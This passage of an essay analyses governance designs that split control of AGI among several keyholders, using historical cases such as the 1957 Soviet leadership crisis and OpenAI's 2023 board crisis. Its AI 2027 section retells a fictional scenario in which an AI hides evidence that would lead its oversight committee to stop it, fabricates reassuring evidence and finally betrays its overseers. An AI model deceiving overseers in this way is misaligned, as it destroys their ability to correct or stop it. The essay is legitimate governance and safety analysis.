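Insiders here include members of the dictator's inner circle, the government and the security forces. They remain the most common cause of dictators' falls even when the count excludes dictators who lasted less than a year. The count covers only dictators who fell, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a given dictator was to fall. It also isn't evidence that insiders protect the public. For example, the Soviet Union remained a dictatorship when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

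Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* presents the argument as a formal model. A much simpler example shows why the threat can fail. Suppose the allies together hold 80% of the power, and a rebellion succeeds with a probability equal to their share. They keep their share if they win and lose everything otherwise. Rebelling then gives them an expected share of 0.8 × 80% = 64%, so they will tolerate any grab that leaves them with more than that. The grab also makes their next rebellion less likely to succeed.

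| Grab | Allies' share before | Value of rebelling | Most the leader can safely take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Second | 64 | 41 | 23 |
| Third | 41 | 17 | 24 |
| Fourth | 17 | 3 | 14 |

After four grabs, the allies have 3% of the power and almost no chance of removing the leader. Svolik calls a leader a contested autocrat while his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat once he has escaped that threat. Stalin was a contested autocrat before his purges and an established one after them. Inner circles rarely remove established autocrats. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

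The leader's success looks inevitable in the example because the allies consider only one grab at a time. Allies who saw all four coming would compare 64 with 3 and rebel at the first grab, when they would probably win. Svolik thinks personal autocracy is rare for a related reason, since a leader has to survive several attempts to usurp power and any of them could provoke a rebellion. A leader with an even chance of surviving each of four grabs would survive them all about 6% of the time.

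AGI keyholders should therefore resist the first breach of the charter, even if it seems too small to justify a fight. Clear rules make this easier. Svolik argues that committees with regular meetings and formal procedures help a dictator's allies notice when he breaks an agreement, and prevent needless confrontations when he hasn't. But Boix and Svolik (2009) find that such institutions restrain a leader only when his allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

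Keyholders are particularly vulnerable after a failed attempt to remove the leader. Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* studies military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. Its results support the view that coups, including failed ones, temporarily make it harder for elites to coordinate against the dictator, which gives him an opportunity to purge them. A charter could forbid the dismissal of any keyholder for a year after a failed vote to remove the leader, unless a court agrees. However, a corrupt keyholder could then call a vote she expects to lose in order to protect her own seat.

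### What happens when the soldiers are machines

If AI systems that obey only the leader replace soldiers and officials, allies who want to remove him will have nobody to recruit. The same systems could watch those allies for signs of a plot. Forethought adds that a leader could replace even the people who helped him stage a coup, so an ally who expects to share power afterwards may be mistaken. The leader could also purge the other keyholders, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*.

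If AI raised the leader's chance of surviving each of the four grabs from 50% to 90%, his chance of surviving all four would rise from 6% to 66%. Nobody knows the true figures, but a modest advantage in each confrontation compounds when a leader can keep trying.

An AI system could be built to stop obeying the leader as soon as the keyholders validly dismiss him, which would make their threat to remove him more credible than a dictator's allies can usually make theirs. The model specification would have to state whose notice of dismissal the system accepts. That person or body would become very powerful, since they could remove an honest leader by sending a false notice or keep a dishonest one in place by withholding a valid one.

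Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. That limit would have to be low, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone. For example, government oversight of a company does not depend on its chief executive's consent.

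### The Soviet Presidium in 1957

After Stalin died in 1953, the Presidium, a committee of about a dozen men, ran the Soviet Union. In theory it answered to the much larger Central Committee of the Communist Party, but the party's rules did little to protect Presidium members. That June, they had army officers arrest a fellow member, Lavrentii Beria, who ran the political police.

The rules required a two-thirds vote to expel a member of the Central Committee and gave that member the right to attend. As Torigian explains in *The Defeat of Beria*, the plotters kept Beria away from the meeting, replaced the prosecutor with a more pliable one and let the general who had arrested him sit among his judges. They ignored the rules because Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest them if they had given him notice of a vote.

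Four years later a majority of the Presidium turned against Khrushchev, the party's first secretary. In Torigian's view, the policy differences were small. Khrushchev had pushed aside his two most prominent colleagues, Georgii Malenkov and Viacheslav Molotov, and had criticised Molotov in front of people who were not even party members. His opponents wanted members to take turns chairing the Presidium. They also wanted the KGB, the successor to Beria's police, to answer to all of them instead of mainly to him.

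Khrushchev's opponents moved against him on Tuesday 18 June 1957, when several of his supporters were away and they had arranged for the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, to be at an army exercise 65 kilometres away. *'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs the crisis from the unedited transcripts of the meeting that followed. The count that afternoon was six to two against Khrushchev. Ekaterina Furtseva, a junior member without a vote, suspected a plot and said Zhukov had to be fetched. He raced back to Moscow, and Khrushchev's side got the formal vote postponed.

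With everyone present, the count was seven to four for removing him. But Khrushchev kept his post during the argument and insisted that only the Central Committee could decide. Long speeches used up time while military aircraft brought the committee's members to Moscow. Zhukov told the Presidium that the army would not support removing anyone from the leadership. On Friday, about 20 Central Committee members demanded a full meeting. The head of the KGB and another marshal led them into the room. One of Khrushchev's opponents recalled saying "today military officers, and tomorrow tanks".

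The Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June and backed Khrushchev. It expelled Malenkov, Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich from both the Presidium and the Central Committee. The decree, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'*, records a unanimous vote, with only Molotov abstaining. This implies that Malenkov and Kaganovich voted for their own expulsion.

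The majority lost because Khrushchev moved the decision to the Central Committee, where he had more support. The rules were on his side, since they gave the committee authority over the party's leaders, but it had never overruled the Presidium in this way. Anastas Mikoian, who sided with Khrushchev, believed that the committee would have approved Khrushchev's removal if the Presidium had presented it as a finished decision. So it mattered a great deal who held Khrushchev's job during the appeal.

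The Central Committee was also a biased judge. The CIA memorandum *The Khrushchev Purge* called it "Khrushchev-packed". Committee members heckled Khrushchev's opponents, and Zhukov read out evidence of the opponents' part in Stalin's killings. Khrushchev had been involved in the killings too, but according to the KGB's head, someone had destroyed the documents that proved it.

We can't separate the effect of the Central Committee's votes from that of the army and the KGB in this one case, because they were all on the same side. Nobody took official minutes in the four days before the full meeting, and the participants later disagreed about who had saved Khrushchev. Helping Khrushchev didn't protect Zhukov for long. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Anti-Party Group* reports that Zhukov won promotion for his support in June and lost his position in October. Khrushchev's colleagues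 tried to remove him again in 1964, this time with the KGB's help, and succeeded.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A case that did not involve soldiers occurred at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled the company, and investors had no vote on the board. Its six members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

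The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but little support outside the boardroom. They gave no detailed explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

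Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive with a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman also lost theirs, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

The directors' votes did remove Altman from his job. But the directors could not run the company without its staff and computing power, and the people who supplied them preferred Altman. Reversing the decision broke no rules, because the directors agreed to leave. Khrushchev had kept his post during his appeal, but Altman lost his immediately and still won. Immediate dismissal is therefore not enough to make a removal last when the dismissed leader can take the organisation with him.

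The case doesn't show how staff would have reacted to clear evidence of abuse. Some may have trusted Altman, some may have objected to the lack of an explanation, and many stood to gain from a planned employee share sale that the crisis put at risk. The case is also a poor guide to a company in which AI does most of the work, because staff there would have less leverage when they threatened to leave, whichever side they were on. Control would depend more on who holds the model weights and whose orders the system follows.

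When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new for-profit company and the power to appoint and remove that company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there, obtained commitments on safety before allowing the change. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair does not sit on the company's board.

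This gives the safety committee a formal stop key and two public officials a reason to watch how the company treats it. But at the time of the reorganisation, nearly everyone on the foundation's board was also on the company's board, so the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors offered little extra protection. The new structure also leaves the problem of 2023 largely unsolved, since staff and investors could again side with a chief executive whom the board dismissed.

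Both cases are famous because the leader survived. Many chief executives simply leave when their boards dismiss them, so these two cases can't show how often formal votes fail. They do suggest asking, before a crisis, what each side could withhold from the other.

### Four safeguards

A charter could let only an outside body, such as a court, dismiss a keyholder, and only for listed reasons such as bribery or incapacity. A, B and C could then no longer remove D for refusing. This safeguard fails if the leader controls the outside body, as when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev's opponents. It can also fail if the court is too slow, because a keyholder who controls armed force or the AGI system could retaliate during the hearing, as Beria's colleagues feared he would. The court could suspend the keyholder's access while it hears the case, but a long suspension would amount to a dismissal.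 A suspension should expire after a few days unless the court renews it, and nobody should be able to use the suspended keyholder's key in the meantime.

Staggered terms stop a leader from replacing everyone at once. Suppose five keyholders serve single ten-year terms, one term ends every two years, and the leader chooses each successor. Counting from the first vacancy, he needs four years to appoint three of the five and eight years to appoint all of them. A unanimity rule therefore lets the original members block him for twice as long as a three-of-five rule does. But these figures hold only if nobody leaves early. Threats, scandals and attractive job offers can lead keyholders to resign, and a patient leader can wait for the terms to end. Eight years is also a long time in AI development, so a keyholder who understood the system when she joined may not understand it by the end of her term.

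It would be better if the constituency that chose a keyholder, rather than the leader, also chose her replacement. If an opposition party appointed D, it would probably replace D with someone who also opposes entrenchment, so the others would gain little by dismissing D. But a leader may find it easier to capture the constituency than the keyholder. He could ban the party, or recognise a friendly faction as its true leadership. If the constituency is a company, a rival keyholder could buy it and end up with two keys. If a constituency can recall its keyholder at any time, a briber could also pay the constituency's leaders to order her to approve.

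The last safeguard is a rule that a vacant key counts as a refusal. If A, B and C dismissed D under a unanimity rule, they would gain nothing until someone filled D's seat. The rule also keeps keyholders from exploiting absences. The Presidium had eleven full members, so the six votes against Khrushchev on the first day were 75% of those present but only 55% of the full membership. His opponents would have won that day if they had needed two thirds of those present, but not if they had needed two thirds of all members. Even the seven votes they had the next day would have fallen just short of that.

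Vacancies can cause paralysis, because nothing that needs unanimity can start while a key is vacant. If each of five keys is vacant 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is vacant about 23% of the time. An enemy could disable a country's AI defences by killing one keyholder. Giving each keyholder a deputy, chosen in advance by the same constituency and equally likely to be unavailable, would reduce the figure to about 1%. But a leader would then have a reason to keep away any keyholder whose deputy was more obliging.

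Once an abuse is under way, a vacancy that counts as a refusal helps it continue, as any other veto would. A stop key is useless when nobody holds it, so a leader could dismiss the one person likely to use it and continue the abuse. If a seat becomes vacant while a dangerous use is already running, a short countdown should start. Unless the constituency fills the seat before the countdown ends, the system should fall back to the narrower mode that the keyholders approved in advance.

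## Applying the steps to published designs

Published designs that give more than one person or government a say over AGI include a treaty organisation led by the United States, a committee in a fictional scenario, a board of experts for an American government project, and a deal between the United States and China. The steps for each are to find the default, count the real keyholders, measure how far apart they are on abuse, and check the threshold, the proposer, the openings for deals and the rules on removal. All four designs are sketches with gaps, which can easily carry over into a charter.

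### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the organisation. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to the supply of AI chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, so the founders would have a near-monopoly on AGI.

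Countries vote in proportion to their equity, while companies can hold equity but get no votes. The United States gets 52% of the equity and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the rules on training AI. Other countries and companies can buy the last 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the basic aims in its model specification. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.

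The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can carry every ordinary decision alone and block every major one. Any four founders can also block a major decision, however few votes they hold, so the United States needs at least five of its eight partners to pass one.

Countries outside the founding group can't block anything the founders agree on, because the founders together have 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need. Outsiders gain influence only when the founders split. If one founder with 2% of the votes dissents, the other eight need votes from outside the group.

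This arithmetic assumes that countries hold all the equity. Control of the project also depends on what happens to the votes that would have gone with equity held by companies, which MacAskill doesn't explain, and on whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes if those countries don't join, which is also unclear.

| Who holds the equity, and how it counts | US share of the votes | Votes the US needs from others for two thirds |
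|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it, and all of it votes | 52% | 14.7 points out of 48 |
| Companies hold 23%, which counts as refusing | 52% | 14.7 points out of 25 |
| Companies hold 23%, which drops out of the count | 67.5% | None |
| The 10% for countries in good standing drops out as well | 77.6% | None |

In the last two rows, only the founders' separate consent restrains the United States on major decisions. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that condition from its voting rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the American government could deploy a model, loosen the limits on its specification and amend the treaty by itself. It might have this power from the first day, because nobody will have bought the last 23% by then. Restoring the founders' consent to the treaty and measuring the two thirds against all the equity, whether or not anyone can vote with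 it, would fix this.

A new model stays undeployed until the founders agree, which is a good default. The protection is weaker after deployment, because the draft treaty makes *when* to deploy a model a major decision but has no provision on what the members then use it for. An American majority could probably direct a deployed system as it liked within the limits of the specification.

Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States would have a veto over enforcement against itself. The other founders would have to rely on kill switches in the data centres, which MacAskill includes in case the United States tries to take the centres over. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to the switches, perhaps individually. But half of the computing power would be on American soil, where American forces could try to disconnect the switches before they were used.

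The model weights have a separate lock. Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and any six of the nine can decrypt them. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock the weights without American consent, although they could never win a vote to release them, and they could run the model on the half of the computing power outside the United States. Such a conspiracy seems unlikely, but it is still odd to give the United States a veto over the decision and not over the lock. The lock also matters less once a model is running, because the data centres then need the weights in usable form.

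MacAskill gives two reasons for thinking that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member will demand checks because it fears the others will disempower it. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

The second argument works only for decisions on the major list. Suppose each of the nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator. The median leader wants it only if at least five of the nine do, and the chance of that is about 0.09%. But the median leader doesn't decide anything under these voting rules. Ordinary decisions depend on the American president alone, so the risk for those is 10%. A major decision needs the president and five others, and the chance that the president and at least five others all want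 to be dictators is about 0.004%. The argument also assumes that leaders who don't want to be dictators would never consent to an abuse, but a frightened or dependent ally might.

The argument from fear is better, but it applies only to abuses that threaten the members. Britain and Japan have strong reason to refuse a plan that would leave them in America's power. They have much less reason to refuse one that benefits the nine at everyone else's expense, or one that a president uses against his domestic opponents. The founders may have similar preferences about the abuse that matters most to outsiders.

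The plan offers outside countries in good standing a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty, but the members vote on who is in good standing. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control.

The United States could easily make deals, because it has defence treaties with most of the other founders and needs only five of them. The other founders have some leverage too. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill doesn't specify who may propose a major decision, and the company that builds the AGI under contract would probably write most of the technical requests.

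The treaty has no procedure for expelling a founder, but an amendment could create one. Members also have to replace the treaty within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner, so they could be renegotiating every key when the United States least needs its partners.

If the final text requires the founders' consent, this design would protect America's partners from America reasonably well, and better than a solely American project would. People outside the nine countries would depend on disagreement among the founders for protection.

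### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might develop superhuman AI. It specifies who sits on the committee that controls the AI and what its members can do, and these rules can be examined like any other charter, although events in the story are not evidence of how real keyholders would behave.

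In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story splits into two endings.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The model is already running, so this is a vote on whether to stop. If one of the six had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and the model would presumably have kept running. If continued use had required approval from two thirds of the committee, four objectors would have been enough to stop it.

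The chief executive also shows what a proposer can do. He pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which the model gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

In the race ending, the company carries on. The model designs a successor, which works out what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none appears. The successor also produces evidence that encourages the committee to trust it more. The members can vote as they please, but they all see what the AI wants them to see, and it eventually betrays them.

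The committee gets more formal rules in the slowdown ending, after rival companies merge into the project. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Changes to the model specification need sign-off from the "full Oversight Committee". This could mean that every member must agree, which would give ten to twenty people a veto, or only that the whole committee votes. If a majority is enough, a committee of ten executives and ten officials needs eleven votes, so a president who controls the officials needs only one executive's support. Even if every member must agree, officials whom the president can dismiss add little protection beyond his own veto.

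An order that the committee formally approves outranks an order from an individual project leader, but a leader's order outranks everyone else's. So by default, when the committee can't agree, the AI obeys whichever leader gives it an order, within the limits of the specification. A safer rule would make it refuse dangerous orders that lack the committee's approval.

All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. This stops one member from secretly using the AI to plot against the rest, and it is probably the best feature of the design. It doesn't protect against a plot that the members share, because nobody outside this group can read the logs.

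The committee faces such a temptation before the 2028 election. Its AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The president and several of his allies are members, and few members support the opposition candidate. The committee still gives both parties the same access. Some members act on principle, but they also know that if they favored one side, a colleague might tell the public, and Congress and the courts would react badly. In the story, then, the election is fair partly because of people who hold no key.

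The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. His opponent, the vice president, replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee members ask whether they need safeguards against their own committee, but mostly avoid answering. The vice president wins, the world grows rich, and a tiny circle still controls the AI. Nobody has settled how to remove them. The story's only attempt at a removal is the White House's early idea of replacing the chief executive, which it drops when employees protest.

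*AI 2027* doesn't offer any of this as a model. A note in the online version describes the slowdown ending as the authors' guess at how humans would most likely stay in control from a bad starting point, in which power was already concentrated. The authors don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, and they promised quite different recommendations.

### An expert board for a government project

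Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a United States government project gives the keys to technical experts instead of politicians and executives. An act of Congress would give a civilian board the legal power to refuse, so the project's leaders could not treat the board's decisions as advice.

The board votes at four kinds of checkpoint: before a model's main training, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever the model is to get more access to systems, data or computing power. At each one, the technical staff must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. The project stops there unless they can make the case and a supermajority of the board accepts it. This is the best default of the four designs. Because the board also votes on new access, staff can't make a harmless use dangerous simply by connecting the model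 to something else.

Stopping a training run is also easy. Any member of the technical staff can halt one by telling a designated contact. A pause longer than about an hour needs the agreement of more senior people, with the board deciding last. The president can also order a halt alone. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that making halts this easy creates some risk of sabotage, which the need for senior approval should reduce.

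She doesn't specify the board's size, but one of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. If the AGI board copied this structure and set its supermajority at two thirds, four of the five members would have to approve. Two could block, and the party limit reserves two seats for people outside the president's party. With a 60% threshold, three members from the president's party could approve anything on their own. Even with the two-thirds threshold, a president could look for friendly experts in the other party.

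Having four checkpoints also blocks more harmless models. If each of the five keyholders independently approves a harmless model nine times in ten, the model passes one checkpoint 92% of the time but all four only 71% of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse would probably accept this, because she thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and that long pauses are therefore likely.

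Shared training probably reduces the distance between the members on technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and she cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with basic ideas about these risks strongly predicted how seriously people took them. A board chosen this way would be cautious and cohesive, and under almost any threshold it would refuse a model that looked dangerous. But its members would also tend to miss the same things, particularly if they came from the few small organisations she suggests as sources of expertise.

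Shared training is much less useful for predicting how people will vote on the use of power. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advising the American government supported using the atomic bomb against Japan. Many other Manhattan Project scientists, who had similar training and had worked on the same weapon, disagreed, and some signed petitions and reports against using it. The choice of panelists therefore determined the advice, and a president who chooses the board could determine its votes in the same way.

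Like the German constitutional judges, experts apply a different standard from politicians, so they might still resist an abuse that politicians would accept. But this board's standard is technical safety, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants its authority limited to that as far as possible, partly so that the board doesn't itself become too powerful.

Suppose a president asks for a model that obeys only him, and the staff prove that it does so reliably, that nobody can steal it and that it won't escape his control. The model would pass a purely technical test, so the board's keys are nominal against this abuse, much like those of the missile launch officers.

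A small change could fix this. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions power concentration as one of the risks the board might set a limit for. Congress could require every safety case to show whose orders the model follows and how it would respond to an unlawful one. The board would then have to refuse the president's model without needing a general right to make policy.

The technical staff are the proposers, since they write the safety cases. The board has some defence against a misleading safety case because it has the same access to data centres and staff as on-site contractors, and because separate teams audit the project and estimate its risks. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan to deal with a coup by people inside the project, but the office that writes it might be in the Department of Defense, under the president. She doesn't cover bribes or job offers to board members, or say who could dismiss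 them.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its promised recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums up the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the plan is also meant to keep unprecedented power out of the hands of a few.

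Both governments have to agree to let each other see how their countries use computing power. They also have to accept that each can destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. Companies have to make their research public and obey their national regulators. The plan includes no vote on later decisions. Its authors expect the world to ban whatever a majority of nations considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

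In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

Under this design, the research continues until both governments agree to stop it, so either can let a dangerous practice continue by refusing. One government can stop the research alone only by threatening destruction that would wreck both economies. That threat may work against an obvious bid for world domination, but hardly anyone would believe it over a disputed training method.

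The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. The critic argues that agreements normally narrow the room for bargaining, whereas this one mostly ensures that both sides are well informed when they threaten each other. The critic doubts that governments would sign without such a procedure, and suspects that the omission is deliberate, because Beijing would reject any tiebreaker that suits Washington. Under nuclear deterrence, radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the signal for destroying data centres would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

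One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author added that even without a better procedure, open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on an unregulated race.

Both can be right. The reply defends the plan well as a way to slow the race, since two frightened rivals might manage that by bargaining case by case. But it is less convincing as a defence of the plan as a system of keyholders, because nobody can tell in advance which acts need whose consent.

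The American and Chinese governments are far apart. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that they disagree about who should keep the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. He thinks the access to algorithms that would attract China would also make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

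But these disagreements concern the balance of power between the two states. Their leaders may be closer on how much power a government should have over its own people, like keyholders A and B on entrenchment. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point without the geometry, arguing that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, a nearly identical plan concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries it out, and they would rationally prefer that one.

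For example, the plan forbids providers to keep records of some AI use, but limits that use to the equivalent of 100,000 advanced chips worldwide. It allows 100 million chips with a partial guarantee against record-keeping and 100 billion with none, so about one millionth of the permitted computing would be fully private. If most of the economy runs on AI, the two governments could watch nearly everything, and neither would have much reason to object if the other dropped the remaining guarantees.

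The plan's author answered that the plan would still work even with far more private use, and that every alternative faces the same problem. He also pointed out that it would leave more companies in more countries with frontier AI and let the public see how developers train it. This openness is a substantial advantage over the Oversight Committee, whose logs stay inside the group. Outsiders could at least find out about many abuses, although they would have no key to stop them.

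Neither government can dismiss the other, which makes this the hardest of the four groups to purge. But each leader can replace the regulators at home, so the keys belong more to the two leaders than to their countries. The plan is supposed to work through deals between them, and nothing prevents them from trading a ban on one kind of research for a concession on tariffs or Taiwan.

### The four designs compared

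The table shows how well each design protects against abuse, not accidents. Where a design doesn't specify something, the entry gives the most likely result.

| Step | Intelsat for AGI | Oversight Committee | Expert board | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default without agreement | New models stay undeployed, but the US directs those already in use | The old specification stays, and leaders' individual orders stand | Training or deployment stops | A disputed practice continues |
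| Real keyholders | The US, and the other founders as a group | The president and some of the executives | None if the abuse is technically safe | The American and Chinese leaders |
| Distance on abuse | Wide if the target is a founder, narrow if it is an outsider | Narrow, with few opposition supporters | Unknown, since members are chosen for technical skill | Wide between the two states, perhaps narrow on control of their own people |
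| Threshold | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders, but the draft treaty omits the founders | Full sign-off on the specification, apparently a majority otherwise | A supermajority for risky steps | No fixed rule |
| Proposer | Not specified, probably the US and its contractor | Company leaders, with advice from the AI | Technical staff, with separate auditors | Regulators, then the two leaders |
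| Openings for deals | Defence, trade and chips | Shares of power within the project | Jobs and appointments | Any issue between the two countries |
| Protection from removal | No rule for expelling founders, but a temporary treaty | None for officials who serve the president | Depends on the act of Congress | Strong between the states, weak for regulators at home |
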